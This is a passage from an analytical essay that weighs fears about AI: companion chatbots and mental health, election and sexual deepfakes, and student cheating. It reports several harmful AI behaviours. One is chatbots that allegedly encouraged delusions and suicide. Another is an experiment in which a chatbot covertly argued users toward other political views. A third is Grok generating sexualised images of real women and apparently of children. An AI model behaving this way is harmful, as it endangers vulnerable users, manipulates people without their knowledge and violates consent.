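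These logs are good evidence of how a spiral unfolds, but they can't be used to estimate how often spirals happen, since the researchers recruited only people who reported harm. Many unharmed users may have received the same declarations of love. It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot caused the harm, because the onset of mania may itself lead a person to stay up all night talking to one. A chatbot could still make that illness worse. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a plaintiff who already had bipolar disorder and claims that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

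The same difficulty affects research on suicidal thoughts. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking than those of comparison groups. The university calls this one of the first causal, long-term studies of companions. But the researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, many of whom had turned to a chatbot when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Any of these troubles could lead to despairing posts even if Replika had no effect, and a comparison group accounts for this only if its members were going through similar troubles.

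A chatbot's behaviour is easier to check than its effect on people. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests whether chatbots behave in ways that researchers have linked to delusions, and cites a growing clinical literature on psychiatric harm after sustained use. A company that finds its model encouraging a delusion in such a test has reason to fix the model, even if no one yet knows how many people have been harmed.

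### Panic or risk?

Parts of the reaction fit the moral panic model well. The threatened group is young people, and a few deaths have come to represent a practice that millions of people take up without disaster. Much of the worry is also about what friendship ought to be, and surveys of well-being can't settle that question.

The state complaints also reflect something of what Garland called "It's not just this", the conviction that one problem is a symptom of a wider decline. As Bernard and Hendrix describe them, they cover suicide, violence, delusions, poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, the collection of children's data and "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes. Some of these may be sound legal claims, but a chatbot's bad tax advice is not evidence that it endangers children, and combining all these claims in one suit encourages people to see AI as a single menace.

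The blame, however, doesn't fit a classic moral panic. In the scare Cohen studied, the Mods and Rockers were themselves the folk devils, but hardly anyone condemns lonely teenagers for talking to chatbots. Garcia, the Raines and the attorneys general accused the companies. The blame also hasn't circulated as Ungar expected it to in a risk society. It has stayed mainly on the firms that built the products, although OpenAI tried to shift some of it to the user by citing its terms of use. On the question of blame, at least, this case therefore counts against the idea that near-term scares are moral panics, but it isn't a typical risk society worry either.

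Bereaved parents and their lawyers brought the first prominent cases, and elected officials followed. The alarm seems to have started with the public, but attorneys general who file nearly identical complaints on the same day are also campaigning, much as moral entrepreneurs do.

Investigators can check many of the claims about present harm because the victims are identified and logs preserve what the chatbot told them. Cohen had to work out what had happened at Clacton from arrest figures and damage estimates, whereas a jury in a chatbot case could read the exact words. But the logs can't show what a person would have done without the chatbot, and neither the logs nor the lawsuits show how often serious harm occurs.

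The fear that companion chatbots will leave the typical young user friendless goes well beyond the evidence. A more limited fear, that they sometimes make things worse for a person who is already in danger, is credible, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

Garcia sued in October 2024 and the number of cases was still growing two years later, so the story has already stayed in the news much longer than a seaside riot would. This is partly because every filing and hearing gives reporters something new to cover, whether or not the public is still worried.

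### Exaggerated or late?

One argument that the alarm is exaggerated is that chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. Some of them will die by suicide or become psychotic in any given year, even if chatbots play no part. Chatbots also keep transcripts, whereas a troubled boy's talk with a friend who says the wrong thing usually leaves no record for a lawyer to quote. Chatbots may therefore look more dangerous than influences that nobody can inspect. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) makes a similar point in passing, that people fixate on companions causing isolation even though research suggests such anxieties are often exaggerated.

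Restrictions also have drawbacks. Someone who is miserable at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and Kirk and colleagues mention accounts of chatbots reducing suicidal thoughts, a benefit that does not show up in lawsuits. Alarm about chatbots may also distract adults from more immediate problems in young people's lives. In the Gallup survey, young people with no friends, online or in person, stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family.

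One reason to think the alarm is late is that companies offered these products to children before researchers began measuring the effects. By the time a year-long study is finished, users have moved on to a newer model with a better memory and a more convincing voice. Known cases probably also understate the harm, since a family has to find the chat logs, suspect a connection and get a lawyer before anyone else hears about it.

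Some effects may also build up too slowly for a short trial to detect. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer got more relief from giving up AI, while the time they spent on it each day made no difference. They did not randomly assign account age, so this is only a hint, but it is what one would expect if AI gradually became part of people's routines. On this view, waiting for conclusive evidence means exposing a generation of teenagers to possible harm, while precautions such as crisis referrals impose very little burden by comparison.

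People on both sides can cite the small average effects, but neither side should rely on them. An average close to zero could mean that chatbots hardly affect anyone, or that they help many people slightly and harm a few severely. At a hypothetical rate of one additional death a year for every 100,000 users, companions would cause 1,000 deaths a year among 100 million users. A year-long trial with 981 participants would almost certainly include none of these deaths. Researchers would need about 300,000 participants for a 95% chance of including one, and far more to distinguish the additional deaths from those that would have happened anyway.

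So the trials neither confirm nor rule out the fears of a parent whose child is already suicidal. A slight rise in loneliness across a large group does not show that anyone died as a result, and the chatbots may have had no effect on the number of deaths or even reduced it.

The evidence so far supports different responses for different people. It gives little reason to assume that every teenager who uses a chatbot is being harmed. But developers have good reason to stop chatbots from encouraging users who express delusions or suicidal thoughts, because they can test for that behaviour and correct it without first knowing how chatbots affect loneliness on average.

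Estimating the rate of severe harm would take the kind of study epidemiologists use for rare side effects of drugs. Researchers would start with young people who had attempted suicide or had a first episode of psychosis, and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar young people who had not. The comparison would have to allow for earlier illness, which can lead to both chatbot use and the crisis. It would also need accurate records of who talked to which chatbot, for how long and about what, and the companies hold most of those records.

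## Deepfakes in elections and in sexual abuse

Deepfakes, or realistic fakes of real people, take their name from a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos in late 2017 with actresses' faces on other women's bodies. Making one at the time usually took hundreds of pictures of the face and hours of computing. Current software can alter a single photograph on request or copy a voice from a short recording.

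In 2019 the Dutch company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography, but much of the public alarm was about elections. The two fears concern different harms. A political deepfake has to reach and influence many voters to change an election, while a sexual deepfake can make a girl's life at school miserable even if every classmate knows it is fake.

### The forecasts for 2024

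In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which had surveyed about 1,500 experts and policymakers, named misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and said that AI was making the problem worse. Dozens of countries were due to vote that year. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the 2026 Midterms* (2026), people expected the American presidential contest to be the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud.

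Two incidents made these warnings seem plausible. Shortly before Slovakia's September 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. It was hard to rebut because it appeared during the pre-election quiet period, when Slovak media had to stop covering the campaign. Šimečka's party came second, and some foreign coverage suggested that a deepfake had swung the election, though nobody had measured how many voters heard the recording or changed their minds because of it. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, argued that the attention it received obscured other influences on the result.

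In the other incident, in January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and criminal charges, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025. PolitiFact adds that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

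### What researchers found in 2024

The best-known count is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. They reviewed every case in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether each maker had meant to deceive and, if so, what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

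They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. In the other 39 cases, a photo editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. The Biden call, for instance, used a fixed recording that an impersonator could have made.

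Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the American election and found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, seven times as often as AI content. One video in *WIRED*'s database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

Seventy-eight cases is a very small number for a year of elections across the world, and the count includes only those that someone noticed and reported. A fake voice message in a family's group chat would probably not have reached the database. The count is therefore better evidence that deepfakes did not flood public debate than that they were rare in private messages. Still, VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute also found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections.

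Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, had predicted something like this before the year began. They argued that fears about AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation were all overblown. On quantity, they argued that misinformation is already plentiful and that demand limits its reach. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot tend to seek it out because it suits what they already believe. Extra fakes therefore mostly compete for the attention of the same small audience.

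A polished fake may be less convincing than a shaky phone video that looks authentic. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, AI also does little to improve the systems that target messages at particular people, most of whom ignore them anyway.

The demand argument explains why fabricated stories can spread without AI. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that AI did not drive two of the main falsehoods before the 2024 election, including the claim that immigrants were eating people's pets. But the argument is less reassuring about close elections, where a fake could matter by motivating more of a party's existing supporters to vote.

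*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the lack of deceptive deepfakes. It found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, because hidden fakes could lead to legal trouble and damage their reputations. NPR (2024) reported, for example, that the Indonesian party Golkar used a deepfake of the dead dictator Suharto to endorse its candidates. Few viewers could have believed he was alive. If fear for their reputations held campaigns back, they would use deceptive deepfakes more once their supporters stopped objecting.

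### The American elections of 2025 and 2026

That is roughly what happened in the United States. In the 2025 race for mayor of New York, Andrew Cuomo's campaign briefly posted a deepfake ad that used racist stereotypes against Zohran Mamdani, who won. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) also describes a fake image of election results that circulated in Utah before the polls closed. In a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, three Republican-endorsed men published AI clips of their three opponents saying outrageous things. The men lost, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*.

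By the midterm elections of November 2026, political advertising that used AI had become a large business. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on such advertisements in 2024. It identifies them through AI disclaimers, news reports and visuals that its staff flag as suspicious.

| 2026 count | AI advertisements found | Spending | Republican share of advertisements |
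|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | not given |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% |

The September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October figures from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the final total, which is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

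These sums cover any advertisement made partly with AI, even one that uses it only to replace stock footage of a handshake, so they are not totals for deepfakes. Advertisers also spent most of the money on showing the advertisements rather than making them, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier argument that AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but no cheaper to distribute. The Wesleyan Media Project nevertheless considers its figures an undercount, because advertisers can use AI without disclosing it. More than 70% of the advertisements found by October carried no disclosure.

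Some of them were plainly meant to attribute false statements to an opponent. Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the Senate in Texas, released an advertisement in which a fabricated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, defaced a Bible with a crayon and said that God was non-binary. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes others, including an invented family photograph of a Michigan candidate with women in niqabs. Four states banned certain political deepfakes and another 27 required some form of disclosure, but no federal law specifically covered them.

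*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes Talarico, who won his Senate race, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. It also reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) similarly concluded that AI ads did not seem to change votes, though its experts thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust.

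Paxton's defeat is weak evidence that the advertisement failed, since he might have lost by more without it. The deepfakes might also have helped the other side. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical* (Shuham, 2026) reports that Democrats used the fakes to accuse Republicans of not caring about the truth, and that one Talarico advertisement carried the label "Made by humans, not AI." FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos mainly please online influencers who already support the candidate. If so, they could bring in donations without winning over anyone else.

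KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, which reports on a Utah Valley University experiment, is compatible with all this. A deepfake can be as persuasive as a genuine video and still change few votes, because genuine campaign material changes few votes too. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect on candidate choice was zero.

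The main change since 2023 and 2024 is therefore in who uses the technology and how openly. A fake call commissioned by one consultant was a scandal in 2024, and two years later major campaigns were publishing deepfakes under their own names. The early sceptics' finding that deepfakes were rare is out of date, but their doubts that deepfakes would change many votes have held up so far.

### Persuasion by conversation

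AI may influence voters more by talking to them than by forging evidence. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people in experiments may say they have changed their minds just to be agreeable, but donating costs them money.

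*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to secret manipulation. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

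These results give some reason to doubt the demand argument. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it extremely hard to convince people of false claims that go against their politics, whatever the technology. But while a video gives everyone the same message, a chatbot can ask doubters why they disagree and answer their objections. The experiments don't refute Kapoor and Narayanan, since persuading someone about an economic policy isn't the same as making them believe a lie. Still, a forecaster who worried only about fake videos in 2023 was probably focused on the less persuasive use of AI.

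A chatbot can sway only the people who talk about politics with it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People mostly asked for facts, such as the date of the vote, and seldom asked whom they should support. In one audit the paper describes, most answers about how, when and where to vote were right about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. A wrong answer about a polling place can keep someone from voting, even if no forgery or persuasion is involved.

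### Exaggerated, averted or early?

The forecasts for 2024 could have failed because the danger was never as large as people said. Precautions might also have averted it, as code repairs may have averted serious Y2K failures. A third possibility is that the danger was real but came later than forecasters expected.

If precautions averted the harm, there should be records of failed attempts, and more damage where precautions were weak. Some such records exist. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. But Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, also tested popular chatbots during 2026 and found that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even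 when they had made the fakes themselves. If safeguards alone were preventing harm, the 2026 elections should have gone badly, given such weak safeguards and high spending, but nobody has shown that they did. It is harder to rule out that precautions helped in 2024, when campaigns may have been more afraid of the consequences.

The argument that the danger came late is stronger for the use of deepfakes than for their effect. Campaigns began using deepfakes on a large scale about two years later than forecasters had predicted. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) made a narrower and more accurate forecast, that one political side would account for most of the use. But even after $187 million of advertising, researchers have found no measurable sign of the predicted effect on election results.

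Kapoor and Narayanan list earlier warnings about AI misinformation, in 2019, 2023 and 2024, each of which followed the release of new tools. They also mention an American bill of 1912 that would have made it a crime to edit photographs of people without their consent. This history gives some reason to doubt the next warning, but it doesn't prove it wrong, because the tools improve each time.

A proper test would be an experiment during a real campaign. A party could show the same accusation to randomly chosen households as a deepfake, as an ordinary advertisement, or not at all, and researchers could then ask how people had voted. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point, they would need roughly 39,000 people in each group. A shift that small could decide a close race, but an ordinary opinion poll of a thousand people would miss it. If the deepfake did no better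 than the ordinary advertisement in several elections while the technology kept improving, the forecast would look exaggerated. If the gap between them grew, that would suggest the forecast had been early. For now, the evidence suggests the forecast was exaggerated, at least about votes.

The effect on trust is more uncertain. Politicians can dismiss genuine but embarrassing footage as fake, a benefit known as the "liar's dividend". Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything at all. But The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy* argues that warnings about deepfakes may have the same effect. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing some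 people deepfakes and others only news stories about deepfakes, and testing how readily each group rejects genuine footage.

### Sexual deepfakes

Kapoor and Narayanan limited their scepticism to political misinformation, and listed sexual images made without consent and child abuse material among the real dangers of AI. Their argument about cost does not apply to such images. A political campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars for a photo editor, but that price would put off most 14-year-old boys who wanted a fake nude picture of a classmate. "Nudify" apps, which produce such pictures from an ordinary photograph, removed the cost and the need to involve an adult.

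Surveys give some idea of how common this is among young people. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in eight knew someone who had been targeted with deepfake nudes, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. *In Deep Trouble* (2024), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school during the previous school year.

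The 15% measures how widely news of these incidents spreads rather than how many people they happen to, since a thousand pupils can all hear about the same picture. Thorn's one in 17 is closer to a victimisation rate, but it relies on self-reports, and a girl whose picture circulates among boys in another class may never learn of it. In February 2026 UNICEF reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had said that someone turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Even if surveys like these are off by half, this form of abuse would still be common.

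AI has also changed child abuse imagery, an old fear about the Internet. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation said it had identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Nearly two-thirds were in the most severe category under British law. The percentage increase means little because the starting figure was so low, and analysts find only what they look for or receive. But they had checked the material themselves, as with the foundation's other counts. Offenders can use the faces of real children and adapt AI models with images of past victims, so the material can harm people even though a computer made it.

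Other counts are much less reliable. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC's CyberTipline had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, but that most came from Amazon, which had found previously known photographs of abuse while checking training data for its AI models. Quoting the million as a count of AI-generated abuse images would greatly exaggerate the problem.

Events on X in the same month showed how quickly sexual deepfakes can spread when a large platform makes them easy to create. In late December 2025, X let users edit pictures on the site by giving instructions to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Many asked it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent clothing, often in public replies to the person in the photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three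 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The group estimated these totals from a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted. The figure for children rests on about 100 images, so it is uncertain by about a fifth either way, before allowing for mistakes about age. The group also did not establish how many of the people shown were real and had not consented. Even a total several times smaller would be very large for less than two weeks.

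X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and a few days later said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations.

### The Take It Down Act

The United States already had a law on the subject, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025 after almost unanimous votes in Congress. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, or to threaten to, whether the images are real photographs or AI fakes. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies, a requirement the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

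The criminal provisions took effect immediately, and in April 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under them. But platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, so the duty to remove images did not yet apply during the Grok scandal. The act would have missed many of those pictures anyway, because it covers nudity and sexual acts, which leaves out most bikini pictures, and it punishes people for publishing an image rather than for making one.

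Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the removal rule, arguing that a platform with 48 hours to decide will take down lawful material to be safe and that the act does little to deter false complaints. Trump added to this worry by telling Congress that he planned to use the law for himself too. These objections to how the law works are reasonable even if the harm is not in doubt. Data on the number of requests, platforms' response times and the share of mistaken removals would show whether the critics were right.

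### The six questions

The fears about elections and sexual abuse differ on nearly every question.

| Question | Election deepfakes | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| What harm, and to whom? | Deceived voters, distorted results, lost trust | Humiliation, fear and blackmail, mostly of women and girls |
| Who gets the blame? | Foreign states and AI companies, then the rival party | The people who make and share the images, the makers of apps, and X |
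| Who raises the alarm? | Expert bodies, officials, journalists and candidates | Victims, parents and child-safety groups, then legislators |
| Can anyone check it against present harm? | Use can be counted, but effects on votes need experiments | Largely, though some victims never find out |
| Does the alarm match the measured harm? | It exceeded it in 2024, and the effect on trust is unsettled | Broadly yes, and it probably came late |
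| Does it fade or last? | It returns with each election | It has lasted and grown |

Like a moral panic, the alarm about elections is disproportionate and somewhat volatile, and the people who raised it look like moral entrepreneurs. But it never settled on a folk devil. Blame moved from foreign governments to technology companies, as Ungar would expect in a risk society, and then became part of an ordinary party quarrel. By October 2026 Democrats were citing deepfakes as an argument against Republicans, which makes it hard to tell how much of the alarm was about AI rather than winning elections.

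Sexual deepfakes come closer to having a folk devil, since the person who makes the image is often a boy at the victim's school. But the accusations are usually true, and many people also blame the app makers. Parts of the reaction could still become disproportionate, for instance if schools treated every teenage boy as a likely offender. In Thorn's survey, only about 2% admitted to making such images, though people have reason not to admit it.

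The idea that near-term scares are moral panics therefore fits election deepfakes better than sexual ones. Anyone who stopped worrying about deepfakes in general because the 2024 elections were quiet would have been badly unprepared for what Grok's users did just over a year later.

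## Cheating with AI in schools and universities

Young people were the culprits in stories about cheating, whereas in most stories about companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes they were the victims. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone with an Internet connection could get a passable school essay in seconds for free. Within a week, *The Atlantic* ran an article titled "The College Essay Is Dead". In early January 2023, New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices.

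The city lifted the block after about four months, and the schools chancellor wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. Schools can't block chatbots on the phones pupils use at home. In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford University, said that other districts had also dropped their bans because they didn't work.

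Many schools and universities turned to detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Trainers writing in Phi Delta Kappan, an education magazine, report that teachers kept asking them to recommend a good detector and wondering whether to go back to pencil and paper. Some did return to handwritten exams, and others began questioning students aloud about their work. In Britain this was partly a return to normal, because universities had let students sit many exams at home during the pandemic. Staff were already worried about cheating in those exams before ChatGPT existed.

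### What students admitted

The first good evidence came from surveys that began long before ChatGPT. Denise Pope, a Stanford lecturer, had surveyed American high school students about cheating for more than a decade through Challenge Success, a non-profit she co-founded. For years, 60% to 70% of them had admitted to at least one form of cheating in the previous month. In 2023, Pope and Lee found that this share had stayed about the same or fallen slightly. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024), which they wrote with colleagues, compared three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. Pope called the early reaction "panic" in a *New York Times* report excerpted by beSpacific.

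The researchers asked about specific acts, such as copying word for word or looking at someone else's answers during a test, which avoids some of the argument over what counts as cheating. Later surveys gave similar results. Chen, Lee and colleagues surveyed 4,354 students at six high schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, and reported in *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) that patterns of cheating had not changed. Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who "Helped" With Chemistry Homework* (2026) extends the data to autumn 2025. Most kinds of cheating remained stable, but students worked together less often when told to work alone, copied homework slightly less, and used AI without permission slightly more.

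These small shifts suggest why the total barely moved. A student who copied chemistry homework from a friend in 2022 and from a chatbot in 2025 counts as one cheat in both years. A student who cheats once in a month also counts the same as one who cheats twenty times, so existing cheats could cheat much more without changing the monthly figure.

The early surveys are therefore good evidence against the prediction that ChatGPT would quickly turn honest students into cheats, but much weaker evidence about cheating today. Lee said at the time that the results might change as students got used to the technology, and Times Higher Education (2026) points out that even misuse data from 2024 reflect an older kind of AI. Chatbots began to handle images and audio in May 2024, and in September new reasoning models began to manage tasks that teachers had believed were safe from AI.

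### Why the counts disagree

More recent surveys ask about AI directly. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on 1,054 British undergraduates polled by the Higher Education Policy Institute in December 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates, including some from surveys designed to make embarrassing admissions easier and one from a close study of 70 undergraduates' work.

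| What researchers counted | Who | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI for assessed work | British undergraduates | 94% | Stephenson and Armstrong |
| AI text put straight into assessed work | British undergraduates | 12% | Stephenson and Armstrong |
| Chatbot help with all or most schoolwork | American teenagers | 10% | McClain and colleagues |
| Belief that pupils at their school cheat with AI at least somewhat often | American teenagers | 59% | McClain and colleagues |
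| Admitted cheating with AI, in surveys designed to reduce embarrassment | College students | 20% to 34% | Rismanchian and colleagues |
| At least one sign of AI doing most of the work | 70 undergraduates | 41% to 70% | Rismanchian and colleagues |

The students most often used AI to explain a concept, and 38% said their university provided AI tools, so the 94% is not a cheating rate. The 12%, up from 3% in 2024, is closer to what teachers feared in 2022. But it leaves out the 25% who edited AI-generated text before using it, which some teachers would also call cheating. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, a group that studies young people and technology, told Education Week (2026) that teachers and students both find it hard to say where acceptable use ends.

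The 59% measures what teenagers believe about their schoolmates, and a few well-known cheats could make cheating seem more common than it is. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) notes that Pew did not ask teenagers whether chatbots had written any of their essays. The belief may still be right. One student in Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone's Doing It* described cheating as something most students now did most of the time.

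Students also hide their AI use. In the study of 70 undergraduates, more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. Researchers can misread the signs, so some of these students may have been telling the truth, but the finding is a good reason to assume that direct self-reports underestimate AI use.

Proven misconduct is a much narrower measure, because a marker has to become suspicious, collect evidence and persuade a panel. In 2023 researchers at the University of Reading submitted exam answers written entirely by AI under the names of 33 invented students. Markers who did not know about the test missed 94% of the submissions, which on average got better grades than real students' work. At that rate of detection, ten proven cases could mean more than 150 offenders. An increase in cases might also mean only that staff were looking harder, just as more arrests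 for "Internet crimes" in the 1990s partly reflected police effort.

### Detectors and false accusations

Software might detect AI writing if markers can't, but the early detectors were poor. OpenAI's detector identified only 26% of AI-written text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company withdrew it in July 2023, six months after its release.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays written by people. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders, but 61% of 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18.

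The false alarms arose because the detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word in a text. Perplexity tends to be low for AI text, because the models usually produce likely words, and for writing by people with a limited English vocabulary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the false alarm rate fell to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate for those rose to 57%. An honest foreign student could therefore reduce the risk of a false alarm by using AI. Dishonest students could also use it to avoid detection. The researchers generated 31 fake college application essays, and after they told ChatGPT to rewrite them in literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

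The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model that was already four years old. Newer detectors are much better. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several commercial ones, and the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even when other software had disguised the text. But they used material such as news articles, novels and reviews, so their results don't show how accurate Pangram is for people writing in a second language under deadline pressure.

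*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides some evidence from students. Pangram flagged 86% of the text from students who had ChatGPT write for them, and 7% of the text from students whom the researchers had forbidden to use AI. Some of the 7% may come from students who broke the rule, so the true false-alarm rate was probably lower.

Even a low false-positive rate matters when a university checks every essay. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 essays contain AI text and a detector catches 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,000, that adds 450 innocent students, a third of everyone flagged. At 1% it adds 90, or one in eleven. A flag with that error rate may justify a conversation with the student but not a punishment. A correct flag doesn't prove cheating either, because the teacher may have allowed the use of AI.

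Some teachers used ChatGPT itself instead of a detector. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written the text. ChatGPT cannot reliably identify its own writing, but it often answered yes, and the instructor withheld grades just as students were due to graduate. The university later cleared several of them.

The fear of being falsely accused affects many more students than false accusations do. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 42% said that the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. One student who did not use AI for essays worried constantly about detectors. Another avoided certain words in case they looked suspicious, so efforts to protect the essay can end up teaching students to write worse.

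### Do students learn less?

The complaint about cheating is that students are dishonest. A later complaint, that students learn less when they use AI, needs different evidence. A student who copies the answer to a problem she could easily have solved has cheated but missed little learning. Another may follow the rules by asking an approved chatbot to explain each step, and still remember nothing a week later.

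*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. In autumn 2023 the researchers divided nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school into three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version with instructions to protect learning, and a control group had no AI. All the pupils then took a test without help.

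Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the test. Those with the protected version did 127% better in practice, and most of the harm to their test results disappeared. The researchers concluded that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, which would make the problem hard for them to notice.

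A larger trial of a protected tutor, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), had less dramatic results. It followed pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Some used Khanmigo, an AI tutor that the researchers had set up to coach rather than give answers. Their maths scores rose by about 1.3 percentile ranks a term, roughly what the same practice website achieves without AI. Most pupils hardly talked to the tutor, and they sent it messages in only 17% of the exercises in which they made a mistake. The trial provides little evidence about the danger of ordinary chatbots, because Khanmigo did not offer the answers that make a chatbot tempting.

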